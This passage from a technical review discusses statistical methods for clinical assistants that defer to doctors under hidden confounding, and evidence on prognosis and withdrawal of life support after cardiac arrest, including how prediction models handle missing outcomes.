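The advice to treat is safe only up to $\Lambda=1.25$. This is a strict limit, because it lets unrecorded facts move a patient's chance of treatment from 80% only to somewhere between 76% and 83%. Suppose half the patients looked frail, and doctors treated 70% of them and 90% of the rest. If nobody recorded frailty, the limit would have to be 2.25, and the records could no longer show whether treatment helps or harms.

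Analysts can't determine the right value of $\Lambda$ from the records, and Ghoummaid and Shalit call the choice a matter of ongoing research. Analysts usually look at how strongly the recorded facts influence treatment and assume that unrecorded facts have a comparable influence. Ghoummaid and Shalit also suggest adjusting $\Lambda$ until the system defers as many cases as the staff can handle. This is practical, but a value chosen to match staff capacity offers no protection if the real confounding is larger than that value allows.

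### Worst-case regret and the cost of deferring

Regret is the difference between the outcome of the best choice and the outcome of the choice actually made. For treatment $a$, Ghoummaid and Shalit take the worst case that the bounds allow, which is the upper bound for the other treatment minus the lower bound for $a$:

$$C(x,a) = Y^{+}(x,\,1-a) - Y^{-}(x,\,a).$$

At $\Lambda=2$, the worst-case regret is $70-54=16$ points for treating and $64-30=34$ points for not treating. We can adapt Chow's rule by replacing the chance of error with worst-case regret. The assistant recommends the option with the smaller worst-case regret if that regret is below the loss the hospital assigns to deferring, and otherwise it defers. Here, the assistant defers if the hospital counts a deferral as a loss of 10 points of survival, and recommends treatment if the loss is 20 points.

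When the assistant cannot defer, the choice with the smallest worst-case regret depends only on whether the midpoint of the bounds on the effect is above a threshold, as *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) shows. Here the midpoint is +9 points and the threshold is zero, so the choice is to treat.

An earlier and cruder rule is to defer whenever the effect interval includes zero, which treats deferral as having no downside. Jesson and colleagues proposed it in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) and tested it on records of premature infants, with simulated outcomes and one characteristic hidden from the models. The error rate fell as the system deferred more cases. *B-Learner* (2023) applied the same rule with a newer way of estimating the bounds. The rule ignores the size of the possible loss, so it defers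 on an interval from −1 to +40 points just as it does on one from −40 to +40.

For withdrawal of life support, the chance of recovery has to be compared with the 1% threshold and its 99-to-1 weighting against wrongful withdrawal. An effect interval compared with zero could never favour withdrawal, because continuing support can't lower a patient's chance of recovery. Suppose doctors withdrew support from 80% of the patients with files like that of the comatose patient at 3%, and 3% of the others recovered. With $\Lambda=2$, the chance of recovery with continued support lies between 1.8% and 5.4%, so the advice is to continue. The lower bound falls below 1% only when $\Lambda$ exceeds 6.

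With no limit on hidden confounding, the range is 0.6% to 80.6%. If a futile continuation counts as 1 unit of harm and a mistaken withdrawal as 99, the worst-case regret is 0.4 for continuing and 79.6 for withdrawing. An assistant that followed this rule could recommend continuing, or defer, but it could recommend withdrawal only by making an assumption about the patients whose support doctors had withdrawn. Different weights would change the regrets, but a range this wide would favour continuing at most plausible weights.

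### Training a model to defer under hidden confounding

Ghoummaid and Shalit's method, called CARED, trains one model to choose between treating, not treating and deferring. The costs of the two treatments are the worst-case regrets above. For the cost of deferring, the method looks at what happened to the patient under the doctor's choice, $a$, and compares the actual outcome $y$ with a bound for the alternative:

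$$C_{\perp} = Y^{-}(x,\,1-a) - y .$$

Deferral has a lower estimated loss when the patient did well under the doctor's choice than when the patient did badly, so the model can learn which kinds of patient the doctors treat well. A second version uses the upper bound $Y^{+}$ instead, which raises the estimated loss from deferral and makes the model defer less often.

Ghoummaid and Shalit prove that if the bounds contain a patient's true outcomes, the choice that minimises these costs is at least as good for that patient as the doctor's choice or the zero-interval rule. This condition is hard to meet because the bounds are for averages. A single patient's survival is either 0 or 1, and bounds such as 54% to 64% contain neither value. The guarantee is more relevant to outcomes on a continuous scale, such as a laboratory value, but even there it covers only patients whose results fall within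 the bounds for the average.

In a simulation with a true $\Lambda$ of about 12, CARED did better than the simulated expert whatever value of $\Lambda$ the analysts assumed. Two earlier methods beat the expert only when the assumed value was near the true one. In a second test, which used the infant records and again simulated the outcomes, Ghoummaid and Shalit made the expert perfect for the 59% of infants whose mothers had worked during pregnancy. CARED did best when it deferred about 60% of cases. That is a good sign, but the mother's employment was in the record, so the test shows that a model can learn to recognise a recorded sign of when the expert is reliable, which is easier than recognising when a doctor has noticed something that nobody wrote down.

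Li and colleagues object to including a patient's outcome $y$ in the cost of deferring, because it depends partly on luck. In their example, the outcome is a score that lies between 5 and 15 without treatment and between 8 and 18 with it. A doctor treats two patients with identical records, and one scores 17 and the other 9. The cost of deferring is $5-17=-12$ for the first and $5-9=-4$ for the second, although the model has the same information about both. Their method leaves out $y$ and sets the target probability of deferral to the overlap of the two intervals divided by their combined range, here $7/13$, or 0.54. The target probabilities for the two treatments come from the midpoints of the intervals, and are 0.39 for not treating and 0.61 for treating. The system picks the option with the highest of the three numbers.

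On the infant records, this method deferred less than a third as often as CARED, and its average outcomes were better than those of nearly all the other trained methods. The objection about luck is reasonable when few patients are alike, but with many similar patients the lucky and unlucky outcomes largely cancel out. Leaving out $y$, the outcomes of past decisions, removes the only evidence in the records of how good the doctors are, so the target for deferral is the same for an excellent doctor as for a poor one.

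The low deferral rate also looks less impressive given how the formula works. In Li and colleagues' own example, a model that matched the targets would recommend treatment (0.61 against 0.54), although the effect could be anything from −7 to +13. In the survival example with no limit on hidden confounding, the intervals are 48% to 68% and 10% to 90%. They overlap by 20 points out of 80, so the deferral number is only 0.25, and the number for treating is 0.55. The system would recommend treatment from records that can't show whether treatment helps. Ignorance about one option should increase deferral, but here it widens that option's interval, which shrinks the relative overlap and lowers the deferral number.

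The two papers' empirical results also conflict. Li and colleagues repeated the simulation and reported that CARED performed much worse when the assumed $\Lambda$ was wrong, whereas Ghoummaid and Shalit had found it robust. All of these tests use simulated outcomes, because only a simulation contains both potential outcomes for each patient.

### Recommending a set of treatments

With more than two treatments, an assistant can rule some out and leave the choice among the rest to the doctor. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) calls this a set-valued policy. In one version, the assistant finds the highest lower bound among the treatments and keeps every treatment whose upper bound is at least that high. Suppose three drugs have survival intervals of 50% to 62%, 55% to 70% and 40% to 52%. The highest lower bound is 55%, so the assistant lists the first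 two drugs and drops the third. With two treatments, listing both is the same as deferring.

In a simulation with four treatments, two were equally good for one group of patients. A conventional policy recommends a single treatment, so it never identified the tie. The set-valued method returned exactly those two treatments for 81% of these patients when it used a linear model, but for only 31% when it used a random forest, which produced longer lists.

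Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues also used real records. For 18,538 cycles of ovarian stimulation in fertility treatment, a second version of the method tended to drop the highest of six hormone doses and keep the middle ones, leaving the doctor free to choose the lowest effective dose. For trauma patients who might need a massive transfusion, the preferred policy deferred 15% of cases. Estimated survival under all the methods was close to what the clinicians had already achieved, so there is no sign that the advice would have saved lives.

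These intervals cover only statistical error, since the method assumes no hidden confounding. With enough records, the intervals would shrink until the assistant listed a single treatment, even if the estimates were biased.

### A test on heart failure records

Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, give developers a procedure for building such an assistant. They tried it on 2,157 hospital stays of patients with acute heart failure whose kidneys had begun to fail. Doctors must either reduce these patients' dose of diuretics, which favours the kidneys, or maintain or raise it, which favours the heart. There are no clear guidelines for this choice. The main outcome was how far creatinine, a blood marker of kidney trouble, had returned to its level at admission, with 100% meaning a full return.

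The assistant can defer for two reasons. One is that doctors nearly always made the same choice for similar patients, so the records contain little evidence about the alternative. This applied to 69 of the 530 stays in the test data. The other is that the effect interval includes zero, which added 139 stays and brought deferrals to more than a third of the total. These 139 were added even though Gutman and colleagues set $\Lambda$ at only about 1.1, which lets hidden facts move a 50% chance of treatment to 47.5% or 52.5% at most.

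The estimated average return to baseline was 45.8% under the first learned policy and 40.9% under the second, compared with 22.1% under the doctors' actual decisions. Reducing the dose for everyone would have achieved 37.6%, which was not significantly different statistically from either learned policy. The better argument for individual advice comes from a second outcome, readmission for heart failure within 30 days. On this measure, the second policy did better than current care, while reducing everyone's dose did worse. The first policy was about as bad as reducing everyone's dose. All these figures are estimates from past records, and Gutman and colleagues say that the real test would be a clinical trial.

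Another reason given for deferring when doctors nearly always agree is that they don't need advice on such patients. This makes sense for diuretics but is less convincing for withdrawal of life support, where doctors may agree because no such patient has stayed on support long enough to prove them wrong.

### Does the clinician know more?

Deferring to the doctor is worthwhile only if the doctor can improve on the model's answer. Ghoummaid and Shalit argue that doctors must know the hidden confounders, because those facts influenced their decisions. But a doctor can know a fact and use it badly. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, cite a study of judges in Louisiana who gave longer juvenile sentences after the state university's football team had unexpectedly lost. An influence like that is missing from the record, but deferring to someone swayed by it does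 not lead to better decisions.

Alur and colleagues devised a test of whether experts add useful information. It pairs patients whose records are nearly identical and repeatedly swaps the doctors' decisions within pairs at random. If the real decisions match the outcomes better than almost all the swapped versions, the doctors must have used information that is not in the record. The researchers applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors added information to a standard risk score, although the score was arguably more accurate than they were. An expert can therefore be worth consulting even when the model is more accurate.

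The test works only when the decision doesn't control the outcome. In the bleeding study, the outcome was whether the patient should, in retrospect, have been admitted. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advising, where the advisers' actions are meant to change what happens to students. There, a link between action and outcome is necessary but not sufficient evidence that advisers target their help expertly. The test fails for decisions to withdraw life support because death follows withdrawal, so the doctors' decisions would match the outcomes almost perfectly even if they had chosen patients at random.

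It is unclear how much deferring to a doctor improves the accuracy of a comatose patient's prognosis. A doctor at the bedside may see movements or reflexes that are not in the file, but doctors learned what those signs mean from the same incomplete outcome data as the assistant. Where neither knows, the result is the same as in the hard infection cases, where doctors were wrong nearly as often as the assistant and deferral only added a burden. There are other good reasons for a doctor to decide, such as knowing what the patient would have wanted, but they don't make the estimate more accurate.

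CARED also assumes, as Ghoummaid and Shalit acknowledge, that the doctors whose decisions it learned from will treat deferred patients exactly as they did before they had the assistant. It can't account for a new doctor, or for one who reacts to the deferral itself. Only experiments with doctors can measure that reaction. The rules also require a model that produces numerical bounds, so language models that answer in prose need other ways to learn when to defer.

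Deferral takes time as well. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) treats the question as one of timing, and compares deferring now with deferring one step later. If $V_{\text{model}}$ is the expected result of following the model for one more step and $V_{\text{doctor}}$ the expected result of handing over now, the system defers when

$$P\big(V_{\text{model}} < V_{\text{doctor}} - c\big) > \tau .$$

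Here $c$ is the penalty for deferring and $\tau$ is the highest risk of a worse result that the designers will accept. Raising either one leads to fewer deferrals.

The harm from a delay depends on what happens to the patient in the meantime. A trauma patient waiting for a second opinion on a massive transfusion goes without blood during the wait. A comatose patient whose doctors keep the ventilator running while they deliberate loses much less, because the doctors can still choose to continue or withdraw it the next day.

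## Evidence on patients who died after life support was withdrawn

Researchers have two indirect ways to study whether a patient would have woken if doctors had continued life support. They can ask outside experts to review the files of patients who died, or follow similar patients in places where doctors rarely withdraw support. Both kinds of study suggest that some of the patients who died could have recovered. The second kind also identifies a group of patients for whom a very poor prognosis is well supported.

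### What the experts thought

Elmer and colleagues used a registry of 2,391 patients whom one hospital treated for coma after cardiac arrest between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 woke and left hospital alive, while 340 left still unresponsive or met the criteria for brain death. Nobody knows whether the other 1,431 could have recovered. The abstract describes all 1,431 as deaths after withdrawal, but the tables list 867 as deaths after withdrawal for a poor neurological outlook and 564 as deaths from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers included the 564 because doctors may have withheld treatments such as dialysis from patients they expected to do badly.

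The 38 experts, from several countries, met by video in groups of three or four. A presenter took them through each file, including the original brain scans and EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), and answered their questions. Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued by choosing one of seven bands from zero to over 50%. This produced 4,381 estimates, about three per patient.

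| Threshold | All experts below it | Experts split | All experts at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 (36.2%) | 686 (47.9%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% | 988 (69.0%) | 373 (26.1%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% | 1,228 (85.8%) | 185 (12.9%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The paper's main result is that for 913 patients (63.8%), at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or higher. If the chance were exactly 1% for all 913, about nine would have recovered, so the result doesn't mean that most of them would have woken. The figure also depends on the size of the panel, since a panel of ten experts is more likely to include an optimist than a panel of three.

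In 18.9% of cases, the experts' estimates were at least three bands apart, which is the distance between "no chance" and "5% to 10%". Their median confidence was "very confident" even in the cases where they disagreed. An assistant that learned to match their confidence would sound sure about patients on whom the experts disagreed.

Elmer and colleagues checked the estimates in two ways. At least a year later, they showed the same experts 34 of the cases again without telling them, and the typical expert chose the same band as before. They also included 30 patients who had in fact recovered, and concealed the outcome. The median estimate for these patients was "over 50%", and no expert went below the band from 25% to 50%. So the experts were consistent and could recognise patients who would do well. But these 30 may have been easy cases, because the presentations covered the whole hospital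 stay and could have included signs of improvement. The study also had no matching test for false optimism, although it could have used some of the 94 patients in the registry who left hospital unresponsive.

A bigger weakness is that the experts knew the 1,431 patients had died. Hindsight may have made the deaths look inevitable and lowered the experts' estimates. But five of the seven bands were above 1%, and the researchers concede that some experts may have felt they should use the whole scale, which would have raised their estimates. The experts had also learned from the same incomplete outcomes as other doctors, so their agreement that a patient had no chance may partly reflect what they were all taught.

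In the registry, half the withdrawals because of a poor neurological outlook took place within 76 hours of the arrest. A quarter of the patients who woke took more than 91 hours to do so.

### The two-sign rule

Guidelines try to prevent such early decisions by telling doctors to wait and to combine tests. The current European guideline, by Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues (2025), *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025*, applies to patients who are still unconscious 72 hours or more after the heart restarted. Doctors must first rule out other explanations for the coma, such as lingering sedatives. A poor outcome is then likely if at least two of these signs are present:

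- The pupils don't react to light and the eyes don't blink when touched, at 72 hours or later.
- Stimulating a nerve at the wrist produces no response in the cortex on either side of the brain.
- The EEG is almost flat, or alternates between bursts of activity and near silence.
- The blood level of neuron-specific enolase, a protein that damaged nerve cells release, is above 60 micrograms per litre at 48 or 72 hours.
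- Continuous jerking of the whole body lasted more than half an hour during the first 72 hours.
- A brain scan shows widespread damage from lack of oxygen.

Three studies with 1,791 patients tested the 2021 version of this rule. They found a false-positive rate (the share of patients with a good outcome for whom the rule predicted a poor one) of 0%, with a confidence interval reaching up to 3.7%. According to *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, an analysis of more than 4,000 patients found that predictions were accurate when any two kinds of test pointed to a poor outcome, but unreliable when only one did.

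Under the rule, almost half of the patients in the validation studies had an indeterminate prognosis, and 21% of those patients recovered. The 2025 version therefore adds signs of a good outcome, such as pulling away from pain or a normal level of neuron-specific enolase, which can offset a misleading sign of a bad outcome.

The American Heart Association's *Part 11* (2025) also advises against relying on any single finding, but it starts the waiting period later. Doctors should combine the test results at least 72 hours after the patient's temperature has returned to normal and sedation has stopped. For patients who were cooled, this is usually five or more days after the heart restarted. If the results conflict, doctors can continue to observe the patient and repeat the examinations. An assistant that applies the 72-hour minimum therefore needs to know which event starts the count and whether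 the patient has had sedatives since.

### Comparison with places that rarely withdraw support

The rule's perfect record could be self-fulfilling if doctors withdrew support from everyone it marked. To find out what happens when support continues, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues compared patients from two international trials, where doctors could withdraw support, with patients from a Korean and an Italian study, where doctors hardly ever did (*Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, 2025).

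The trial group had 497 patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support for neurological reasons, always more than 72 hours after the arrest. The researchers matched as many of them as possible with Korean patients and, separately, with Italian patients. Matched patients had the same number of signs and a similar propensity score, the estimated chance that doctors would withdraw support given facts such as the patient's age and how long the heart had stopped. A good outcome meant being independent in basic daily activities six months later. Elmer and colleagues used a looser standard, counting anyone who was conscious at discharge, even if dependent on others.

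| Matched patients | Pairs | Good outcome: withdrawn / continued | Survival with severe disability: withdrawn / continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more signs, Korea | 133 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 15% |
| Two or more signs, Italy | 69 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 25% |
| Any number of signs, Korea | 298 | 0.3% / 18% | 1% / 14% |
| Any number of signs, Italy | 166 | 0% / 26% | 1% / 22% |

The result for patients with two or more signs is strong. Including the Korean and Italian patients who had no match, 413 such patients stayed on support and none became independent again. That is compatible with a true chance of up to about 0.7%, which is below the 1% threshold. Some doubt remains because, as Elmer and colleagues point out, doctors who never withdraw support may still treat patients less intensively when they expect a poor outcome. The Korean registry also supplied one of the rule's three validation studies,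 so this result is not fully independent of the rule's validation.

The results section and tables show that the good-outcome figures in the last two rows cover all the matched patients, about half of whom had two or more signs. The abstract, however, attributes these figures to patients with "an indeterminate prognosis", meaning at most one sign. Nobody with two or more signs had a good outcome, so the rate among matched patients with at most one recorded sign who stayed on support was 55 of 148 in Korea (37%) and 43 of 94 in Italy (46%). The difference for patients with an indeterminate prognosis is therefore about twice as large as the abstract reports.

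The share of these patients who would have recovered well with continued life support may be lower than 37% to 46%. Doctors in the trials may have seen bad signs that nobody recorded, which would be hidden confounding. The matching also did not account for how long patients had been unconscious. Half the withdrawals came more than 143 hours after the arrest, in patients who still had not woken, whereas a Korean patient who woke on the fourth day could count as a good outcome. This may be why the recovery rate among undecided patients in the validation studies was much lower, at 21%.

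Another of Lagebrant and colleagues' comparisons is also less alarming. They matched all eligible trial patients, whether or not doctors had withdrawn support, with Korean and Italian patients, and 31% to 32% of each group had a good outcome. They estimate that about 85 of the 497 patients would have had a good outcome if support had continued. That is about three percent of the 2,768 eligible trial patients, a difference that a comparison between different countries and kinds of study could easily miss. There is good evidence that withdrawal prevented some recoveries among patients with at most one sign, but the number is uncertain.

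Waiting longer did not make withdrawal safer. When doctors withdrew support after the median time of 143 hours, 23% to 30% of the matched patients who stayed on support had a good outcome, compared with 10% to 15% when doctors withdrew it earlier. Patients in the later group were less likely to have two or more signs (54% against 71%). Doctors seem to have acted sooner in the clearer cases, and many of the patients in the later group still had an uncertain outlook when support ended.

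### Patients followed for a year

Goetze and colleagues followed 101 patients in eight German hospitals, which avoided the need to compare countries. All were still in a coma three days after the arrest, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 43 had died and 33 had a good outcome, meaning roughly that they could live independently. The researchers recorded reflexes, EEG, the response to nerve stimulation and neuron-specific enolase, but not brain scans.

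Within 14 days, 16 patients had two or more signs, and none of them did well. This agrees with the Korean and Italian results but adds little certainty, because zero out of 16 is compatible with a true chance of doing well as high as 17%.

Of the 15 patients with two or more bad signs in the first seven days, one had a good outcome. That patient had a very abnormal EEG and absent reflexes in the first week, but no bad signs by the second. A doctor who applied the rule once and withdrew support would have ended the life of someone who was going to recover. A low false-positive rate can also be misleading. The rule wrongly marked one of the 30 patients with good outcomes, or 3%, but one of the 15 patients it marked, or 7%, had a good outcome.

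Repeating the tests reduced such errors. When the researchers used each patient's first result instead of the latest one within 14 days, the false-positive rate rose from 3% to 18% for reflexes and from zero to 10% for EEG. But an EEG can improve without the patient recovering. According to *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, about half of patients with poor outcomes have the worst EEG patterns 12 hours after the arrest, but only about 10% have them after the first week.

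Behaviour also became more informative with time. Goetze and colleagues scored it on a 23-point scale of responses such as following a command. The best score within 14 days separated patients with good outcomes (median 17) from those with poor ones (median 4), but the first score did not. Adding the best score to a model based on age and test results raised the AUC from 0.888 to 0.925.

The study's main weakness is that it left out 39 patients whose doctors withdrew life support within four weeks. Goetze and colleagues compared the test results of these patients with those of the patients the study followed. The excluded patients looked at least as badly injured as those with poor outcomes. For instance, 48% had no cortical response to nerve stimulation, against 7% of patients with poor outcomes and none with good ones. A model fitted to the patients who stayed on life support gave 27 of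 the 30 excluded patients with complete data at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome.

This makes it less likely that doctors withdrew support from many people who would have recovered, but doesn't rule it out. Few of the 101 patients resembled the excluded ones, and only three lacked a cortical response, so the model's predictions for the excluded patients were partly extrapolations. The excluded patients' behaviour scores may also be low because they died early, after a median of 11 days, and had less time to improve. One of them, aged 36, had only a 20% predicted chance of a poor outcome. The researchers suspect that support was withdrawn from this patient because of serious illness outside the brain, but they did not study the reasons for individual decisions.

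### What an assistant can say with confidence

It is defensible to predict a very poor outcome for a patient who is still unconscious after the recommended wait, has no sedatives left in the blood, and has at least two signs of a poor outcome that persist when doctors repeat the tests. An assistant could report that none of 413 such patients who stayed on life support in Korea and Italy regained independence. It should add that the true chance could still be as high as about 0.7%, and that this is the chance of regaining independence, not of waking.

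For a patient with at most one bad sign, it is unsafe to confidently forecast a poor outcome. In the validation studies, 21% of these patients did well. Among Goetze and colleagues' patients with no sign or one in the first week, 29 of 71 (41%) did, though this leaves out early withdrawals of life support. Both figures are far above the 1% threshold. The assistant should advise continuing support for now and name the tests that are missing or need repeating. It should also say how many tests the count is based on, because "no bad signs" means little if doctors have done only one test.

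An estimate of 3%, like the one for the comatose patient at the start, is too high for someone with two confirmed signs, if the outcome is independence, and looks much too low for someone with one. The patient's age or other illnesses may justify the figure, but a doctor who sees only "3%" can't tell whether it is based on several tests that agree or on a record missing most tests.

### Why the forecast doesn't settle the decision

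Continued support also led to more survival with severe disability. Among matched patients with two or more signs, 15% in Korea and 25% in Italy were alive but severely disabled after six months, while every patient whose doctors withdrew support had died. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that 69 of the 303 trial patients with two or more signs would have survived with severe disability if support had continued. Some people would consider such survival worse than death, while others would want to live.

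The simple threshold of 1% has no place for this difference, because it recognises only recovery and no recovery. Suppose death counts as 0 and independence as 1, and let $v$ be the value that the patient would put on life with severe disability. If $p_g$ is the chance of independence, $p_s$ the chance of survival with severe disability and $b$ the burden of further intensive care, continuing is better when

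$$p_g + v\,p_s > b .$$

For a patient with two signs, $p_g$ is close to zero and $p_s$ is perhaps 0.2, so the decision depends almost entirely on $v$. If $v$ is negative, the patient would want support to stop, and if it is clearly positive, the patient might want to go on even with no realistic hope of independence. For a patient with one sign, we assume $p_g=0.3$ and $p_s=0.15$. If we ignore the burden of care, continuing is better unless $v$ is below −2, meaning the patient considers severe disability more than twice as far below death as independence is above it. Few people may feel that way, but some do refuse treatment at such odds, and Elmer and colleagues accept that a family can rightly choose withdrawal even when recovery is possible.

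The European guideline recommends that doctors discuss the prognosis separately from the decision to withdraw support, and consider the patient's preferences, age and other illnesses in that decision. The Resuscitation Council UK gives the same advice. The American Heart Association recommends early and regular talks with whoever speaks for the patient, including about how uncertain the prognosis is and when it may become clearer. It also warns that most studies classify outcomes only as favourable or unfavourable, without detail about how survivors live or what they would have wanted.

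An assistant trained on those studies adopts their division between good and poor outcomes. If its developers counted severe disability as a poor outcome, "99% chance of a poor outcome" could describe a patient with a one-in-five chance of surviving. The assistant would be more useful if it gave separate chances for death, survival with severe disability and independence. The family and the doctors could then consider what the patient would have thought of each.

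## Prediction models trained on records with missing outcomes

An assistant that reports a chance of recovery has to learn it from past patient records, many of which describe patients who died after doctors withdrew life support. Before training a model, its developers must decide how to treat those deaths. They can count each one as a failure to recover, leave the patient out, give extra weight to similar patients who stayed on support, or use experts' estimates of whether the patient would have recovered. Each choice rests on an assumption about the missing outcomes that developers can't verify from the records.

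### What each method assumes

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, use a formula that makes the methods easy to compare. In the notation of the coma example, it is

$$P(Y_1{=}1\mid x)=\mu_1(x)+\pi_0(x)\,\delta(x).$$

Here $\mu_1(x)$ is the recovery rate among patients with record $x$ who stayed on support, and $\pi_0(x)$ is the share of patients with that record from whom doctors withdrew support. The only unknown is $\delta(x)$, which is the recovery rate the withdrawn patients would have had if they had stayed on support, minus $\mu_1(x)$. Any method of handling the missing outcomes amounts to choosing a value for $\delta(x)$.

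In the earlier example, doctors withdrew support from 80% of the patients with files like the comatose patient's. Of 1,000 such patients, 200 stayed on support, and six of those 200 (3%) recovered.

| Handling of the 800 missing outcomes | Recovery rate assumed for them | Estimate for the next patient |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures to recover | 0% | 0.6% |
| Leave them out | 3% | 3.0% |
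| Leave them out and reweight the rest | 3% | 3.0% |
| Experts choose "1% to 5%", entered as 1% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Experts choose "1% to 5%", entered as 5% | 5% | 4.6% |

With the usual threshold of 1%, the first row favours withdrawal and the others favour continuing.

Counting the deaths as failures assumes that every withdrawal was correct. This gives the lowest estimate that the files allow, so the estimate can only be too low. Schoeffer and colleagues call this approach ubiquitous in biomedical research, and point out that it makes little sense to build a model to improve decisions while assuming that past decisions were perfect. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) measures the effect of a similar shortcut for diabetes, poor kidney function and anaemia, which a laboratory test can confirm or rule out. When only the highest-scoring 10% of people were selected for testing, models that treated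 "no recorded diagnosis" as "no disease" found 23% to 29% fewer true cases than models trained on test results. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving deaths after withdrawal less weight, a compromise between counting them fully and leaving them out. At half weight, the estimate in the example is 1.0%, which is exactly the threshold.

Leaving out patients whose support was withdrawn assumes that they would have done as well as patients with the same record who stayed on support. Doctors usually withdraw support from the patients who look worse, so this assumption probably overestimates how well they would have done.

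Reweighting tries to correct for the selection. If doctors continued support for one in five patients of a certain kind, each of those patients counts five times in training. This restores the right mix of recorded facts, but patients with the same record still get the same weight, so the estimate in the table doesn't change. If doctors kept the one in five on support for a reason that nobody recorded, reweighting gives extra weight to patients who don't represent the rest. It also can't help when doctors withdrew support from every patient of a kind, because there are no patients to reweight. Schoeffer and colleagues say that both problems occur in their data. Some patients had almost no chance of staying on support, and doctors were influenced by what families told them, which the files don't contain.

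A related method copies the outcome of the most similar patient who stayed on support. It has the same bias as leaving patients out and also needs a good measure of similarity.

Expert estimates can err in either direction, and converting them to numbers requires another choice. The experts whom Elmer and colleagues recruited picked bands such as "1% to 5%" rather than exact figures. Suppose three of them choose "no chance", "up to 1%" and "1% to 5%" for the same patient. Their average estimate is 2% using the top of each band and 0.3% using the bottom. A convention unrelated to the patient therefore determines which side of the threshold the patient's training label falls on. Schoeffer and colleagues used the top of each band, as did Shen and colleagues in their main models, which skews both sets of expert labels towards optimism.

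### Ten models with the same accuracy

Schoeffer and colleagues trained ten versions of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The versions differed only in how they handled the 1,650 patients from whom doctors had withdrawn support. They tested each version on the 1,026 patients with known outcomes, always using patients left out of its training, and then compared the versions' predictions for the other 1,650.

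| Handling of withdrawn patients | AUC, known outcomes | Withdrawn patients given 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures to recover | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Leave out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Leave out and reweight the rest | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Copy the most similar patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use each expert estimate separately | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Use the average expert estimate | 0.927 | 6.9% |
| Use the most optimistic estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |
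| Use estimates only where experts agree | 0.926 | 10.9% |
| Use estimates only where all are 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |
| The same, with reweighting | 0.921 | 42.7% |

A hospital that compared these models in the usual way would find no reason to prefer any of them. Yet at a 1% threshold, one version would support withdrawal for about 860 of the 1,650 patients and another for about ten. The last six rows all start from the same expert ratings, but their results range from 0.6% to 43.9%, so after collecting expert opinions, someone still has to choose how to combine them.

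For 323 patients (19.6%), at least one version gave a chance of 1% or less while another gave more than 10%. The largest disagreements were between the version that counted deaths as failures and the version that copied the most similar patient's outcome. For 40 patients, the first gave 1% or less and the second gave more than 50%.

The models also ranked patients differently, so shifting all of one model's predictions up or down would not make it agree with another. Seventy-four patients were in the bottom third for recovery under at least one model and in the top third under another. The model trained on the most optimistic expert predicted a chance of recovery above 70% for one patient, while the model that copied similar patients predicted less than 5%. For another patient, these two models disagreed in the opposite direction.

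The 19.6% figure needs caution because it depends on which methods one considers credible. It compares the most extreme of ten predictions, so adding an eleventh method could raise it but not lower it. Several of the ten also rest on assumptions that Schoeffer and colleagues know to be false. The three versions that used all the ratings (separately, averaged, or at their most optimistic) never disagreed with one another this much.

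Predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models make different predictions, also occurs when every outcome is known. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models on medical images such as blood cells and breast ultrasounds. For each combination of task and model type, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. Statistical tests almost never found a difference in accuracy between the copies, but at least some copies disagreed on 1.2% of the images in the most stable combination and 50% in the least stable. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest using several models together and passing a case to an expert when the models disagree.

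That remedy is less effective for withdrawn patients. Among the images, models tend to disagree less as they become more accurate, and researchers can check how often unanimous models are wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues found that their versions disagreed more about withdrawn patients than about patients with known outcomes, so random variation in training doesn't explain the whole difference. A vote among the ten versions would also depend on which methods the developers included. Even if all ten agreed, they could share an error that nobody would ever discover.

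### A choice between two kinds of error

Shen and colleagues made the choice adjustable. Of their 2,497 patients, 1,068 had known outcomes (726 recovered and 342 did not). Each of the other 1,429 had a reference value $\tilde p_j$, the average of the experts' estimates. The researchers trained a small neural network $f$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_{i\in C} w_i\,\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)}{\sum_{i\in C} w_i} \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{j\in U}\big(f(x_j)-\tilde p_j\big)^2 .$$

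$C$ is the group of patients with known outcomes, and $U$ is the group without. In the first term, $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a probability forecast, which grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the outcome that occurred. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for a patient who recovered and $\omega$ for one who did not. The second term penalises distance from the experts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. With $\omega=1$ and $\lambda=0$, the model learns from known outcomes alone. Shen and colleagues tried 42 combinations and tested other kinds of model, including boosted decision trees.

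| Model | AUC, known | Brier score, known | Mean gap from experts, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, outcomes only ($\omega=1$, $\lambda=0$) | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural, moderate alignment ($\omega=8$, $\lambda=0.5$) | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural, strong alignment ($\omega=32$, $\lambda=4$) | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |
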